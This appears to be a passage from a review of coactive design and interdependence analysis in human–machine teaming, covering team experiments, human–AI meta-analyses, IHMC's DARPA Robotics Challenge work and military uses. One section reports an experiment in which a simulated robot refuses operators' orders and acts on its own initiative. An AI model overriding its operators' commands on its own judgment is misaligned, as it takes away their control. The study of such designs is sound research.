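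They do not recommend coactive design as the replacement. They see the interest in teamwork as an understandable reaction to a narrow tradition, but warn that models built around a single idea, such as teamwork or trust, would also restrict design choices. In their work on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to the automation. Research on levels of automation did not help them. Interdependence analysis might have helped a little more, since a designer could draw up a table for each arrangement, but it has no rule for choosing between them.

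Two other participants in the debate agreed with Johnson and colleagues about levels but proposed different remedies. In Kaber's summary, Mary Cummings saw no use for levels beyond classifying systems, and wanted designers to start from the kind of expertise a task requires and how uncertain its conditions are. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does what, while designers need to know who *can* do what. Her diagrams show the limits of each agent's abilities and where those abilities overlap, so that a team can use the overlap when conditions change. The performer's columns in an interdependence analysis table record similar information, but Naikar used a different method, cognitive work analysis.

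Johnson and colleagues claim in the 2011 article that interdependence has "a great deal of predictive power". It mainly predicts what a design will need. A designer can use it to tell that an operator who judges obstacles will need a picture of them, but not how many more obstacles the robot will then pass safely. Researchers who study levels of automation tried to predict amounts, such as how much workload falls, and often failed. Coactive design makes fewer such predictions, so it has fewer that could turn out wrong.

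### Which decision comes first

If all this is right, it seems designers should study interdependence before they decide what to automate. Kaber puts the steps in the opposite order. In his 2019 sequence, designers use levels of automation at the concept stage to find feasible allocations and predict their results. They add coactive design during detailed design, once they have data on the agents' abilities and a planned workflow. They use it again to fine-tune prototypes, using interdependence analysis to check whether the automation is a good team player.

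This settlement gives every method a place, but it removes the central claim of coactive design. In the footstep example, suppose a concept team decides that the machine plans and the person approves. The programmers then write a planner that produces each path as a fixed whole, since nobody has asked for anything else. When a later analysis shows that the operator should be able to move a single step, the programmers have to rewrite the planner. Kaber's sequence also requires a planned workflow as an input to coactive design, whereas in the 2018 version of the method the analysis produces the workflows.

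The strict opposite does not work either, because a designer cannot colour the cells without some idea of what the machine can do, and engineers often learn that only by building it. The 2014 method allows for this by working in a cycle. The conclusion is therefore best read as advice to consider both questions together from the start and to be ready to change the automation in response to the analysis.

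Feigh and Pritchett agree with Johnson and colleagues about the timing. They want designers to settle the allocation deliberately and early, before the technology and interfaces exist, while there is still room to consider the trade-offs. The two groups differ mainly in what they want designers to produce by that point. Feigh and Pritchett want an assignment of functions, tested against the teamwork it requires, while Johnson and colleagues want a set of possible relationships, with more than one performer for many of the functions.

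### Is the table itself an allocation?

The interdependence analysis table first breaks a task into parts, then lists a performer for each part and a rating of how well each partner could do it. A reader unfamiliar with coactive design might well describe it as a function allocation chart with extra columns.

Baber and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, use interdependence analysis in much this way. They turn the four colours into scores from 3 down to 0 and add them up for each team member. They liken the result to the Fitts list, though they grant that coactive design has an advantage over that list. They study groups of people and software agents in which sometimes a person takes the lead and sometimes a machine does, so they use the scores to decide who should do what at a given moment.

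If a designer scores the performers in the table for Fong's robot in this way, with green as 3 and red as 0, the result is as follows:

| Required capacity | Robot as performer | Operator as performer |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Green, 3 | Red, 0 |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow, 2 | Yellow, 2 |
| Steer past or around it | Green, 3 | Orange, 1 |
| Total | 8 | 3 |

The robot wins 8 to 3, and Fong did make it the performer. But his design was interesting because the robot asks the operator for help with the one capacity where it is rated only yellow, and the total doesn't show this.

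Adding the scores can also pick the wrong performer. Suppose a task has four necessary steps. One partner is green for three of them and red for the other, and scores 9. A second partner is yellow for all four and scores 8. The first cannot finish the task alone, while the second usually can. Scoring the supporting team members this way would be worse, since indispensable help (orange) would get 1 point and help that saves a little time (green) would get 3.

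These faults come from the scoring, and Johnson and colleagues can fairly say that they never added up the colours. Their better reply is that an allocation selects one arrangement, while the table records several without choosing between them. In the collision avoidance example, a designer may support all eight workflows, so that the team can choose one during the work or switch when one partner fails.

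The reply has limits. Supporting a workflow costs time and money, so designers still have to choose. Johnson and colleagues advise them not to build the alternative when one partner is clearly better, a judgment that requires the kind of comparison Fitts and colleagues recommended in 1951. If the designer leaves two workflows open, the team also needs a way to pick one, perhaps within seconds. The table does not provide a rule for this, but a score or a fixed assignment does, however crudely.

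The 2014 table is also vulnerable to the argument's first premise, because it lists subtasks in a hierarchy and rates them one row at a time. Johnson and his colleagues at IHMC later reduced this weakness with the joint activity graph, though they still start by decomposing the task.

Later work has brought the two traditions closer. Jurriaan van Diggelen and Johnson developed Team Design Patterns, simple diagrams of how people and machines share work and pass it between them. Van Tuijn and colleagues say the patterns expand traditional models of task and control allocation. Few people who call their work function allocation today would object to adding a column for help to an allocation table, and Roth and colleagues already ask designers to examine interdependence.

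If function allocation means any method for deciding who does what, the interdependence analysis table is a way of preparing an allocation. Johnson and colleagues attack a narrower version, in which each function goes to a single owner. The table does not fit that definition, because it always includes a cell for the other partner. The choice of definition matters less than when the designer assigns the functions. A designer who assigns each function first will build displays and controls for the chosen owner, and a second partner who could have helped may have no way to see the work or affect it.

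## Experiments on autonomy and teamwork

If a designer gives one partner no way to see or affect the other's work, the team should do worse than it could, however capable the machine is. Researchers could test this claim by comparing two groups that use the same machine, one with good support for interdependence and one with poor support. The experiments closest to this test each leave out part of it.

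### More autonomy without more support

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent move around nine rooms of coloured blocks and must together deliver blocks to a drop zone in a set sequence. They cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room. The person also gives the agent its orders.

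Johnson and colleagues programmed the agent to make no mistakes and to remember everything it had seen, so nobody could go wrong by trusting it too much. They then varied how much it did on a single order:

| Treatment | What one order covers | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One action, such as picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Several actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
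| 3 | Finding or delivering a block of a given colour | Which room to search |
| 4 | The whole game | Everything |

In every treatment the agent reported when it had finished an order, but not where it was or what it had seen. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out any other support for interdependence. They expected that as autonomy rose, the agent would take less work to manage but become harder to follow. At some point, they predicted, the added difficulty would outweigh the saved work, so the team with the most autonomous agent would not be the best.

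The participants were 24 students at Delft, aged 19 to 39, who trained until they could play well and then played each treatment once. As expected, they ranked the agent as less demanding as its autonomy rose, but also found it harder to tell what it was doing and would do next. The Friedman test, which compares rankings, gave 34.2 for the first trend and 49.7 for the second, both well above the 7.8 needed for statistical significance.

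The results on team performance are much weaker. As autonomy rose, average completion times improved and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83% of participants were not fastest in the fourth treatment. This is weak support, because about 75% would be expected if all four treatments were equally good, and with 24 participants the difference is two people.

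The game was probably too noisy to show a difference. Johnson and colleagues put the variation between runs at about 160 seconds, while a mistake might add about 30 seconds of duplicated work. If 160 seconds is a standard deviation, an experiment would need roughly 450 participants for the usual 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference between two treatments. With 24, it could reliably detect only a difference of about two minutes or more.

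The errors fit the prediction better. The agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often in the fourth treatment than in any other. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. They lost five of these in the fourth treatment and three in the first, where the person had the most instructions to give. The two players also wasted effort by holding blocks of the same colour, almost only in the fourth treatment. But that was the only treatment in which the agent could choose a colour for itself, so the design nearly guaranteed this last result.

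Participants preferred the third treatment, and 63% thought it had performed best, compared with 17% for the fourth. Their reasons included being able to anticipate the agent and still having control.

The experiment shows that people lose track of an agent that does more and reports nothing. No treatment added support, so the experiment does not show that better support would fix this. The fourth treatment also took away the person's ability to redirect the agent, so the errors may come from lost directability as much as lost observability. A fifth treatment, in which the fully autonomous agent announced which colour it was fetching, would have tested the causal claim more directly.

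An earlier experiment, reported in Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, did combine autonomy with announcements. Ten students at Indiana University led a simulated robot on an imaginary planet. The students measured rocks by finding boxes and solving the multiplication problems inside, while the robot looked for a place to transmit the results from. Each student did three four-minute runs with a robot that only followed orders, and three with a robot that could act on its own as time ran short. The second robot announced when it changed its goal and gave a reason when it refused an order.

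Students transmitted their results in an average of 2.6 of the three runs with the more autonomous robot, compared with 0.8 with the less autonomous one. They gave the more autonomous robot an average of 54.4 commands and the other 79.9. Nine of the ten students gave the more autonomous robot an order that it refused, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot and much more like a member of the team (7.0 against 3.5 on a nine-point scale).

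The contrast with Blocks World suggests that autonomy works better when the machine explains itself, but Schermerhorn and Scheutz did not test a robot that took the initiative silently. Much of the gain probably came from the initiative alone, since the robot was programmed to start transmitting by itself when a student had waited too long.

### What teammates tell each other

Johnson's group ran a second Blocks World experiment on soft interdependence, the optional help that makes work go better. In *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues report that twelve people played in teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight. Those sizes add up to 28, so some people must have played in more than one team. The players could talk freely, and the researchers made the task more interdependent by requiring more complicated sequences of colours.

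Players could have finished every game without sharing information, but typically about 60% of what they said was about where blocks were or what progress they had made, such as picking up a block. In the simpler games, players mostly described what was in the rooms and assigned tasks. As the sequences got harder, they did less of both and mostly gave progress updates. This makes sense, because a player holding the third block needs to know when the second has arrived.

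A designer can use this finding to decide what a machine teammate should report, though the answer probably changes with the task. Johnson and colleagues present soft interdependence as a "performance factor", but their evidence about performance is thin. They report how often people talked, not how well the teams did, and they did not compare talkative teams with silent ones. People may also share information out of habit when it makes no difference. The paper mentions no software agents in these teams, so the experiment cannot show whether people would use the same reports from a machine.

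### Measuring who helps whom

Counting messages misses help that people give without talking. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count actions instead. They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it (pre), the facts it makes true (add) and the facts it makes false (del). An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players in which the first creates the conditions for the second:

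add(first player's action) ⊆ pre(second player's later action)

Suppose one cook puts an onion on a counter and another picks it up. The first action makes "onion on counter" true, and the second requires it. Biswas and colleagues call this interdependence constructive if the object ends up in the goal, here a finished soup, and does not simply go back and forth between the players. The second condition stops two players from scoring highly by handing each other the same onion.

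Biswas and colleagues applied the measure to a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve onion soup. They tested four agents, each trained by a different method to cooperate with partners it had never met. In one kitchen, the layout forces the players to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, either player can make soup alone, but passing onions across the counter is faster. Of the 36 people they recruited, five took part in a pilot and the other 31 each played 16 rounds with the agents.

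In the kitchen that required cooperation, teams' scores had a correlation of 0.81 with their constructive interdependence. In the other kitchen, the correlation was only 0.19, and the agents missed 70% to 98% of the opportunities to cooperate that people gave them, depending on the agent. They missed 37% to 41% in the first kitchen. Biswas and colleagues conclude that a good score does not prove good teamwork, because a person can make up for an agent that ignores them.

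The high correlation is less informative than it looks, because if every onion and dish has to cross the counter, a team cannot serve more soup without more handovers. Among the best teams of people and agents in that kitchen, a score of 100 came with 20 constructive interdependences and a score of 120 with 24 or 25, so the two rose almost exactly in proportion.

The count of missed openings also uses a broad definition. Putting an onion on the counter counts as an opening whatever the player intended, and players sometimes have to put one down because they can carry only one thing. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, participants rated their agreement that their partner responded to their attempts to work together at an average of 3.33 out of 5, slightly but significantly above neutral.

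In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues retrained agents with a bonus for constructive interdependence. The agents cooperated more and scored about the same. The researchers present this as a positive result because the extra cooperation did not hurt performance. But it did not improve performance either, which is a problem for the view that more interdependence makes better teams.

Coactive design does not quite claim that, because Johnson and colleagues want designers to support useful relationships, and a handover that saves no time is not useful. The formal measure also leaves out most soft interdependence in this game. For example, a player who stays out of a partner's way creates no fact that the partner's next action requires.

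### When the pair does worse than the better partner

IHMC's principle of designing all work as joint work assumes that a second partner usually has something to add. Research on people using AI gives reason to doubt this. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with an AI system to the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

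Combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.23). Adding the AI helped when people outperformed it (g = 0.46), but adding people hurt performance when the AI outperformed them (g = −0.54).

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people and an AI working together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another, using the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

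In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. This is a narrow kind of joint work, in which the person often cannot ask the AI anything or change how it works. The analysis also excluded tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone, so it provides no evidence about hard interdependence. Both points are a fair defence of coactive design, but the defence becomes too easy if any disappointing result can be blamed on poor support. To avoid this, designers would have to specify beforehand what support a team needs and then test whether teams with that support do better.

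In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better partner (−0.35). The −0.35 figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they regard as a sanity check, so the automated analysis may still contain errors.

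The most interesting finding in the 2026 analysis for the argument about function allocation is that combinations did better when people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different subtasks. This was true both compared with people alone (p = 0.005) and compared with the better partner (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain (0.22) was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that AI should do only the parts at which it is clearly better, which is close to what Fitts and colleagues advised in 1951.

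The finding is exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Experiments that divide the labour may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to divide. Still, the pattern fits function allocation better than it fits designing all work as joint. Teams that divide the work can also have mutual support, but these analyses do not separate teams that had it from teams that did not.

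Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and their reading is more hopeful. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to do worse than the better partner without feedback (−0.17) and better with it (0.12), though neither estimate clearly differs from zero.

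The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results (−0.31), and explanations with feedback with better ones (0.3, again not clearly different from zero). Berger and colleagues think people need feedback to learn when an AI is reliable. In coactive terms, feedback makes the AI more predictable, so this is some of the better evidence that support matters apart from the machine's ability. But none of the studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, and the researchers call for such experiments.

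### What coordination costs during the work

Even useful support takes time and attention. In *RT4T*, Johnson and colleagues separate measurements taken before the work (what a team could do), during it (how well the team uses its options) and afterwards (how well it did). The interdependence analysis table belongs to the first group. It can show that a partner could help, but the time and attention needed to ask for that help become clear only during the work.

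A simple calculation shows when a message is worth sending. Let p be the chance that it prevents a mistake, L the time the mistake would cost, s the time it takes to send, r the time each teammate takes to read it, and n the size of the team. The message saves time overall if:

p × L > s + r × (n − 1)

If a mistake wastes 30 seconds, as in Blocks World, and sending and reading a message take two seconds each, a message in a team of two takes four seconds in total. It saves time on average if it prevents a mistake more than about 13% of the time. In a team of eight, seven people have to read the message, so it takes 16 seconds of the team's time and has to prevent a mistake more than half the time. A larger team may also have more mistakes to prevent, but an announcement that helps a pair can easily waste a larger group's time. If a mistake wastes an hour instead of 30 seconds, nearly any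 relevant warning is worth sending.

Time does not fully measure the effort of directing an agent. In the 2012 experiment, the number of orders fell steeply as the agent's autonomy rose, but players' idle time barely changed. Johnson and colleagues think players may have given orders while walking. Participants still ranked the treatment with the most orders as the most demanding, so the effort was probably mostly a matter of attention.

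Schermerhorn and Scheutz found something similar. Over the three runs, students gave the obedient robot a command about every nine seconds and the more autonomous one about every 13. This saved time, but they did not measure more rocks (an average of 6.4 with each robot). They got more of the multiplications right with the more autonomous robot, 4.5 against 3.5, but with ten students the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

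A busy machine is also a poor sign of good coordination. In Blocks World, the agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy rose, but the teams entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks as before. Some of the agent's extra activity was fetching blocks that the person was already carrying.

### From games to real work

Johnson and colleagues expect their 2012 results to generalise, based on research into human teams and their own field exercises. The effects may well be larger in real work. The Blocks World agent never made a mistake, so people lost little by not watching it. A real robot does make mistakes, and an operator who cannot follow what it is doing will miss some of them. A mistake in a collapsed building can also be far worse than losing 30 seconds.

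Each participant played each treatment once, whereas a professional works with the same machine for months and learns to predict what it will do without being told. Unlike the Delft students, the nuclear operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's study became more aware of the situation as automation increased. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online crowdwork sites gained less from AI than other participants did, which also suggests that results depend on who takes part.

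The experiments support the claim that people lose track of a capable machine that tells them little, and that in a simple game they then get in its way and duplicate its work. The case for coactive design also depends on better support making the whole team faster or more accurate, which these games have not tested. Their results also give little idea how large the effect would be for trained crews with real equipment.

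## The method in practice, from the DARPA Robotics Challenge to today

The laboratory games tested how people work with an existing machine. The fullest evidence on whether coactive design helps the designers comes from a robotics competition. In June 2013, DARPA held the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of a contest to develop robots that could help people after disasters. Johnson and colleagues based the IHMC team's whole system on coactive design. They had nine months to prepare, so they had to decide early which abilities were worth building.

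### The competition

Each team remotely operated a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. In the first task, the robot walked over mud, hills and debris. In the second, it picked up a hose, attached it to a spigot and turned a valve. In the third, it climbed into a car, drove along a road with turns and obstacles, and climbed out.

Every team attempted each task five times over a 56-hour period, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. DARPA varied details such as object positions and the valve's resistance without telling anyone in advance. It also imposed a delay of at least half a second on every team's connection and ranked teams partly by how little data they used. DARPA said it limited data to encourage autonomous robots. The IHMC team accepted the penalty for using more data so that its operator could take part in the work.

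Of the 126 groups that entered, 26 qualified. IHMC won with 52 of 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. The data penalty was small. IHMC scored 95 for saved data, where higher is better, and WPI had the highest score of the nine leading teams, 99.

### Picking up the hose

Johnson and colleagues explain their design through one subtask, picking up the hose. Their interdependence analysis table compared two arrangements, one with the robot as performer and one with the operator. In words instead of colours, the main ratings and the decisions that followed were:

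| Required capacity | Robot | Operator | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Finds it easy | Leave it to the operator |
| Keep balance while walking | Can do it | Can hardly help, because of the delay | Make the walking program reliable |
| Position the hand | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails | Support both, and let each help the other |
| Check the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it with a good view | Give the operator that view |

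The team could have written a program to recognise the hose, but expected it would never be as reliable as a person. For similar reasons, they left out automatic obstacle avoidance for walking. Johnson and colleagues say these choices saved a lot of time, which they spent on making the operator an effective partner.

The robot still had to know where the hose was before it could walk to it or reach for it. So the team gave the operator a virtual hose to drag across the screen until it lined up with the real one in the video and sensor data. Software then used the virtual hose's position to plan the robot's footsteps.

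The virtual hose also let the operator see when the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted, because the virtual hose moved away from the real one on the screen. The operator could correct the error by dragging the virtual hose back. In the five hose runs, the operator made 34 such corrections, and Johnson and colleagues think that ignoring the drift could easily have made a run fail.

The operator needed a different feature to check the grasp, because the robot's hand covered the hose when picking it up from a table. The team added a second view, a three-dimensional model viewable from any angle. The operator changed the angle an average of 34 times per run and used the model for 87% of the commands given through the two views.

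To position the hand, the operator moved a virtual arm and saw the resulting pose before the robot moved. The virtual arm turned green if the robot could reach the pose and red if it could not. The operator used it for 99% of arm commands and controlled single joints directly for the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues say they would have failed three of the five runs without direct joint control. Designers who rely on usage counts can therefore misjudge which features matter.

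### The script that failed

The team at first had the robot replay a script of a successful hose grasp by itself, and gave the operator control over each step only after many failures. Johnson and colleagues use the episode to show that designers can use the table to foresee the side effects of automation. The robot was already rated in the table as unable to check a grasp and unreliable at positioning its hand, but the team wrote the script anyway. The episode is therefore better evidence for the method's last stage, in which designers recheck the system after each change, than for the table's ability to prevent a bad design.

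In the competition, the operator ran 50 scripts, an average of ten per hose run. Half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check their progress and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered every time by retrying, adjusting something or taking a different approach.

A rough calculation shows how much the recoveries mattered. Eight failures in 50 is a rate of 16%. If failures were independent and any one of them ended the run, a run of ten scripts would succeed about 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰). A team that could not recover would probably have made its scripts more reliable or used fewer of them, so the real difference would be smaller. The operator may also have stopped some scripts that would have worked, so fewer than half may have needed help.

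The same approach helped in the driving task. In one run, the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back away from a building. The automatic method for shifting into reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what was wrong and had another way to engage reverse.

### How much of the win came from the method

The competition score reflects everything about the IHMC team, not only coactive design. The most obvious other explanation for the score is the walking program, which the team had spent much of its effort on. IHMC's engineers also had years of experience with walking robots before the competition began.

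The results give some support to this explanation. Among the nine leading teams, those whose robots fell less often tended to score higher, with a correlation of about −0.78. IHMC and WPI had the fewest falls, 12 each, while the team in ninth place had 29. But WPI finished 13 points behind IHMC, so falls alone don't explain IHMC's lead. Falls are also a crude measure of walking, because a robot that gets stuck early has fewer chances to fall.

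Coactive design may deserve some credit for the walking program too, since the table showed that nobody could help the robot balance. But most engineers would probably have reached the same conclusion from the half-second delay.

The method more plausibly influenced the choice not to build a hose-recognition program, because the competition rules pushed teams towards autonomy. Johnson and colleagues credit coactive design with turning their attention from the robot's autonomy to the team of robot and operator. However, they are reporting on their own method and victory. Their article also does not describe how the other teams divided work between robots and operators, so a reader cannot tell whether IHMC's approach was unusual.

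### From the 2015 finals to IHMC's present robots

For the next phase, DARPA gave the leading teams a physical robot. IHMC came second in the finals in June 2015. Its robot completed all eight tasks, but the robot from the South Korean university KAIST completed them faster and won. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels, so it spent less time balancing on two legs.

The second success makes it unlikely that the first was luck. But the same institute brought its engineers and walking expertise to both events, so the finals do little to show how much the design method contributed.

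Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, traces what the IHMC laboratory built next. (Loco-manipulation combines walking with handling objects, as in opening a door and going through it.) In 2014 and 2015, operators could place virtual objects and run scripted behaviours. Calvert describes 2016 to 2019 as an era of hard-coded behaviours. By 2023 the laboratory had developed action sequences that people could edit while the software was running. These solve the problem the team first met with the hose script, when they had to write a new script because one hand was badly placed.

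Calvert names coactive design as one of three foundations of the current system. Another is the affordance template, a virtual model of an object, such as a valve wheel, that an operator lines up with the robot's view of the real one. NASA's Valkyrie robot used a template to turn a valve in DARPA's trials. The template resembles IHMC's virtual hose, but Calvert treats it as a separate line of work from coactive design. This supports Johnson and colleagues' concession that a creative designer could have invented their features without the method.

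Observability, predictability and directability are three of the 20 characteristics Calvert wants in such software, along with speed, reliability and ease of debugging. The system can now take Alex, IHMC's newest humanoid, through a door automatically and repeatedly. It also uses YOLO, a widely used program for detecting objects in camera images. A robot using such a program, trained on hoses, might rate yellow or even green for recognising a hose. Leaving recognition to the operator made sense in 2013, with nine months to prepare, but the ratings behind that decision are now out of date.

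The dissertation's three hypotheses are that the robots' behaviours are fast, that people can write new ones quickly, and that people can quickly adapt, extend and combine them. None concerns how much coactive design contributed. Johnson also served on the dissertation committee and had recommended Calvert for a job at IHMC. The dissertation is therefore good evidence that the ideas lasted within the laboratory that produced them, but not an independent judgment of the method.

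### Reviewing a design that already exists

Outside IHMC, several groups have used interdependence analysis for purposes other than designing a new machine, including the safety review of weapons that contain machine learning. The US Navy's Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity certifies that weapons are safe. If software performs a critical function by itself, the rules require a close check of its code, which isn't practical for a machine-learning program. A function that a person can oversee counts as less autonomous and therefore less critical.

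Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, proposed using the interdependence analysis table to find where a person could step in. They combine 31 possible causes of failure in AI systems with at least 15 functions of a weapon, which gives reviewers at least 465 combinations to consider.

Nagy and Miller tried the idea on an unclassified example, a truck carrying two robots that deliver packages. Their version of the table has 15 capacities. For each one, they name the part of the robot that does the work and describe how a person can observe, predict and direct it through the screen. For instance, a vision program identifies the customer, and a person can check the identification. Nagy and Miller warn that some systems may not allow such a check, and that reviewers may then have to accept the risk.

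This table described a design without changing it. The screen's designers already knew about interdependence analysis and had let users cancel a delivery, take manual control or switch to a different recognition method. A screen without these controls would have been a harder test, because the analysis would have had to reveal the missing controls. Nagy and Miller also considered only the arrangement in which the robot does the work, so they left out the role reversal that helps designers notice other kinds of support.

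They say the analysis does not completely solve the problem of evaluating machine learning in weapons, but that it adds detail to the questions reviewers ask. They suggest that the Navy consider requiring an analysis with every system submitted for certification. They also point out that a user's right of final approval means nothing if the user does not know enough to judge the program's output.

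### Planning a robot that does not exist yet

The joint analysis of interdependence and trust from Delft is again used at the design stage, but only on paper. Centeio Jorge and colleagues illustrate it with a person and a kitchen robot making French fries. The person does not know how to fry and is afraid of getting burnt, so the robot must fry. The robot is not allowed to hold a knife, so the person must chop. The person refuses to peel potatoes alone but will do it with the robot.

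In the 2014 table, the person would be green for peeling, and a designer could reasonably leave the whole job to them. In the Delft version, the designer also considers whether each partner is willing, and so learns that this arrangement would fail. Willingness can also depend on the role. Centeio Jorge and colleagues give the example of someone who would carry a light object alone, or a heavy one with a robot, but would not want a robot's help with the light one.

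The focus group of firefighters and researchers discussed a robot that the fire department drives by remote control. The participants were asked to imagine that it could move through a burning building on its own. Four of the five said the table would help with planning, and four mentioned using it to design a robot or AI for a particular task.

These are opinions about a 20-minute exercise. Centeio Jorge and colleagues did not build or alter a robot, so they could not test whether using the table leads to a better robot. The clearest effect on a design was on the table itself, which they changed in response to earlier interviews with four researchers.

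### Giving the table to the operators

Air battle managers direct military aircraft from a control centre and decide which one should take each task. In *Viewing Air Battle Management Through the Lens of Interdependence*, Peterson, McGuirl and colleagues (2021) turned the interdependence analysis table into a decision aid for this work, built with Excel macros. Its colours showed how well each aircraft's weapons and sensors suited a task, and the researchers updated the colours as the mission developed. The aid also greyed out tasks that clashed with an aircraft's current assignment and outlined the most capable aircraft for each task.

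Eight newly trained managers worked through three simulated missions with ten updates each. Four had the aid, and four had only the usual information, such as a map and each aircraft's fuel and weapons. An experienced manager supplied the correct decisions for comparison. The group without the aid made more errors of every type overall, and more errors in each mission.

In the first mission, an attack on a defended target, all four managers with the aid succeeded and all four without it failed. (Peterson and colleagues call both groups the control group at one point, apparently by mistake.) If the aid had made no difference, a split that extreme would occur about 3% of the time. In the second mission, bad weather hid the target at the last update. All four managers with the aid responded correctly, while three of the four without it left aircraft circling in extreme weather. This result is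 less convincing because a difference at least as large would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

Peterson and colleagues report no statistical tests, and they gave the aid to people who had never flown an operational mission. More experienced managers might know the effects of weather without help. The aid also did several things at once, so the benefit could have come from its recommendations or from its record of which aircraft were busy.

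The features Peterson and colleagues describe are also closer to function allocation than to coactive design, because outlining the most capable aircraft for a task is a way of choosing which one will do it. The study suggests that a clear display of abilities helps beginners assign work, but it provides little evidence on whether the table helps engineers design machines that support their human partners.

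### Borrowing the ideas but not the table

European aviation researchers in the SafeTeam Consortium took a more selective approach. Their *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) is a guide for people with little training in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. They developed it alongside two assistants, one for air traffic controllers and one that warns pilots of an unstable approach to landing. It is meant to provide about 80% of the benefit of a full analysis for 20% of the cost.

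The SafeTeam Consortium praises coactive design for treating the person's contribution as equal to the machine's and for keeping the operator involved. It also lists drawbacks. A formal task analysis takes time and money, possibly too much for some projects. People's work changes after a new system arrives, so displays and controls that suited the original job may no longer be adequate. When a machine makes operators' work easier, they tend to get extra duties, which leaves them less attention for working with the machine. The consortium calls this the law of stretched systems, after the work of David Woods and Sidney Dekker.

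Its last objection is that the 2014 method doesn't let designers return directly from choosing a mechanism to the analysis, although engineers often discover a technology's limits only when they try to build it. Johnson and colleagues do let designers return to the analysis, but only after evaluating the mechanism. Their experience with the hose script suggests that designers do this in practice, though returning sooner would take less work.

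The consortium's own guide starts with a hierarchical task analysis, despite the complaint about cost. Designers then allocate the tasks to people and machines and look for risks in that allocation. They record the new arrangement in a table that lists each operation, who does it, which other operations it affects and what could go wrong. In the landing example, the assistant's prediction of an unstable approach affects how the pilots monitor speed and direction and what they say to each other.

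This table records how automating one task affects others, which the Fitts list does not. However, it has no column rating how well another partner could help, and it still produces an allocation of tasks. Coactive design shaped the consortium's method, particularly through its principles about sharing intentions and accepting direction, but the designers of the two assistants used a different table.

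### The missing comparison

None of these projects compared designers who used the interdependence analysis table with designers who used function allocation. Peterson and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment, but they compared operators rather than designers. The teams in the robotics competition differed in their engineers, software and experience as well as in their design methods.

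A direct test would randomly assign design teams to coactive design or function allocation and give them the same robot, task and deadline. Operators would then try all the systems without knowing which method had produced each one. The researchers would also record how many hours the analysis took, since the time it takes is one of the main complaints about the interdependence analysis table. The allocation teams should use a recent method, because Feigh and Pritchett's requirements already make designers consider teamwork, and a comparison with the bare Fitts list would be too easy a test for coactive design.

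Such a test would require many design teams. If the better method improved results by one standard deviation, a large effect, researchers would need about 17 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting it. For an effect half that size, they would need about 64.

A cheaper experiment could compare only the requirements that each method produces. Groups of engineers would receive a description of a robot whose operators had already shown which displays and controls they needed, and each group would write a specification using its assigned method. Researchers could then count how many of the needed features each specification included. IHMC's direct control of single joints would be a good test item, because operators rarely used it but the team would have failed three runs without it.

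## Interdependence analysis applied to AI software agents

Engineers developed coactive design for robots, but the same questions arise with AI software agents, which are programs built on language models that plan multi-step work and carry it out with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Much of the recent research on how people supervise these agents concerns programming, so a programming task is a good test case for the interdependence analysis table.

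### Upgrading a payment library

Suppose an online shop takes payments through a library, which is ready-made code that other programmers maintain. A developer and a coding agent have to move the shop to a new version of the library. The example and its ratings are invented.

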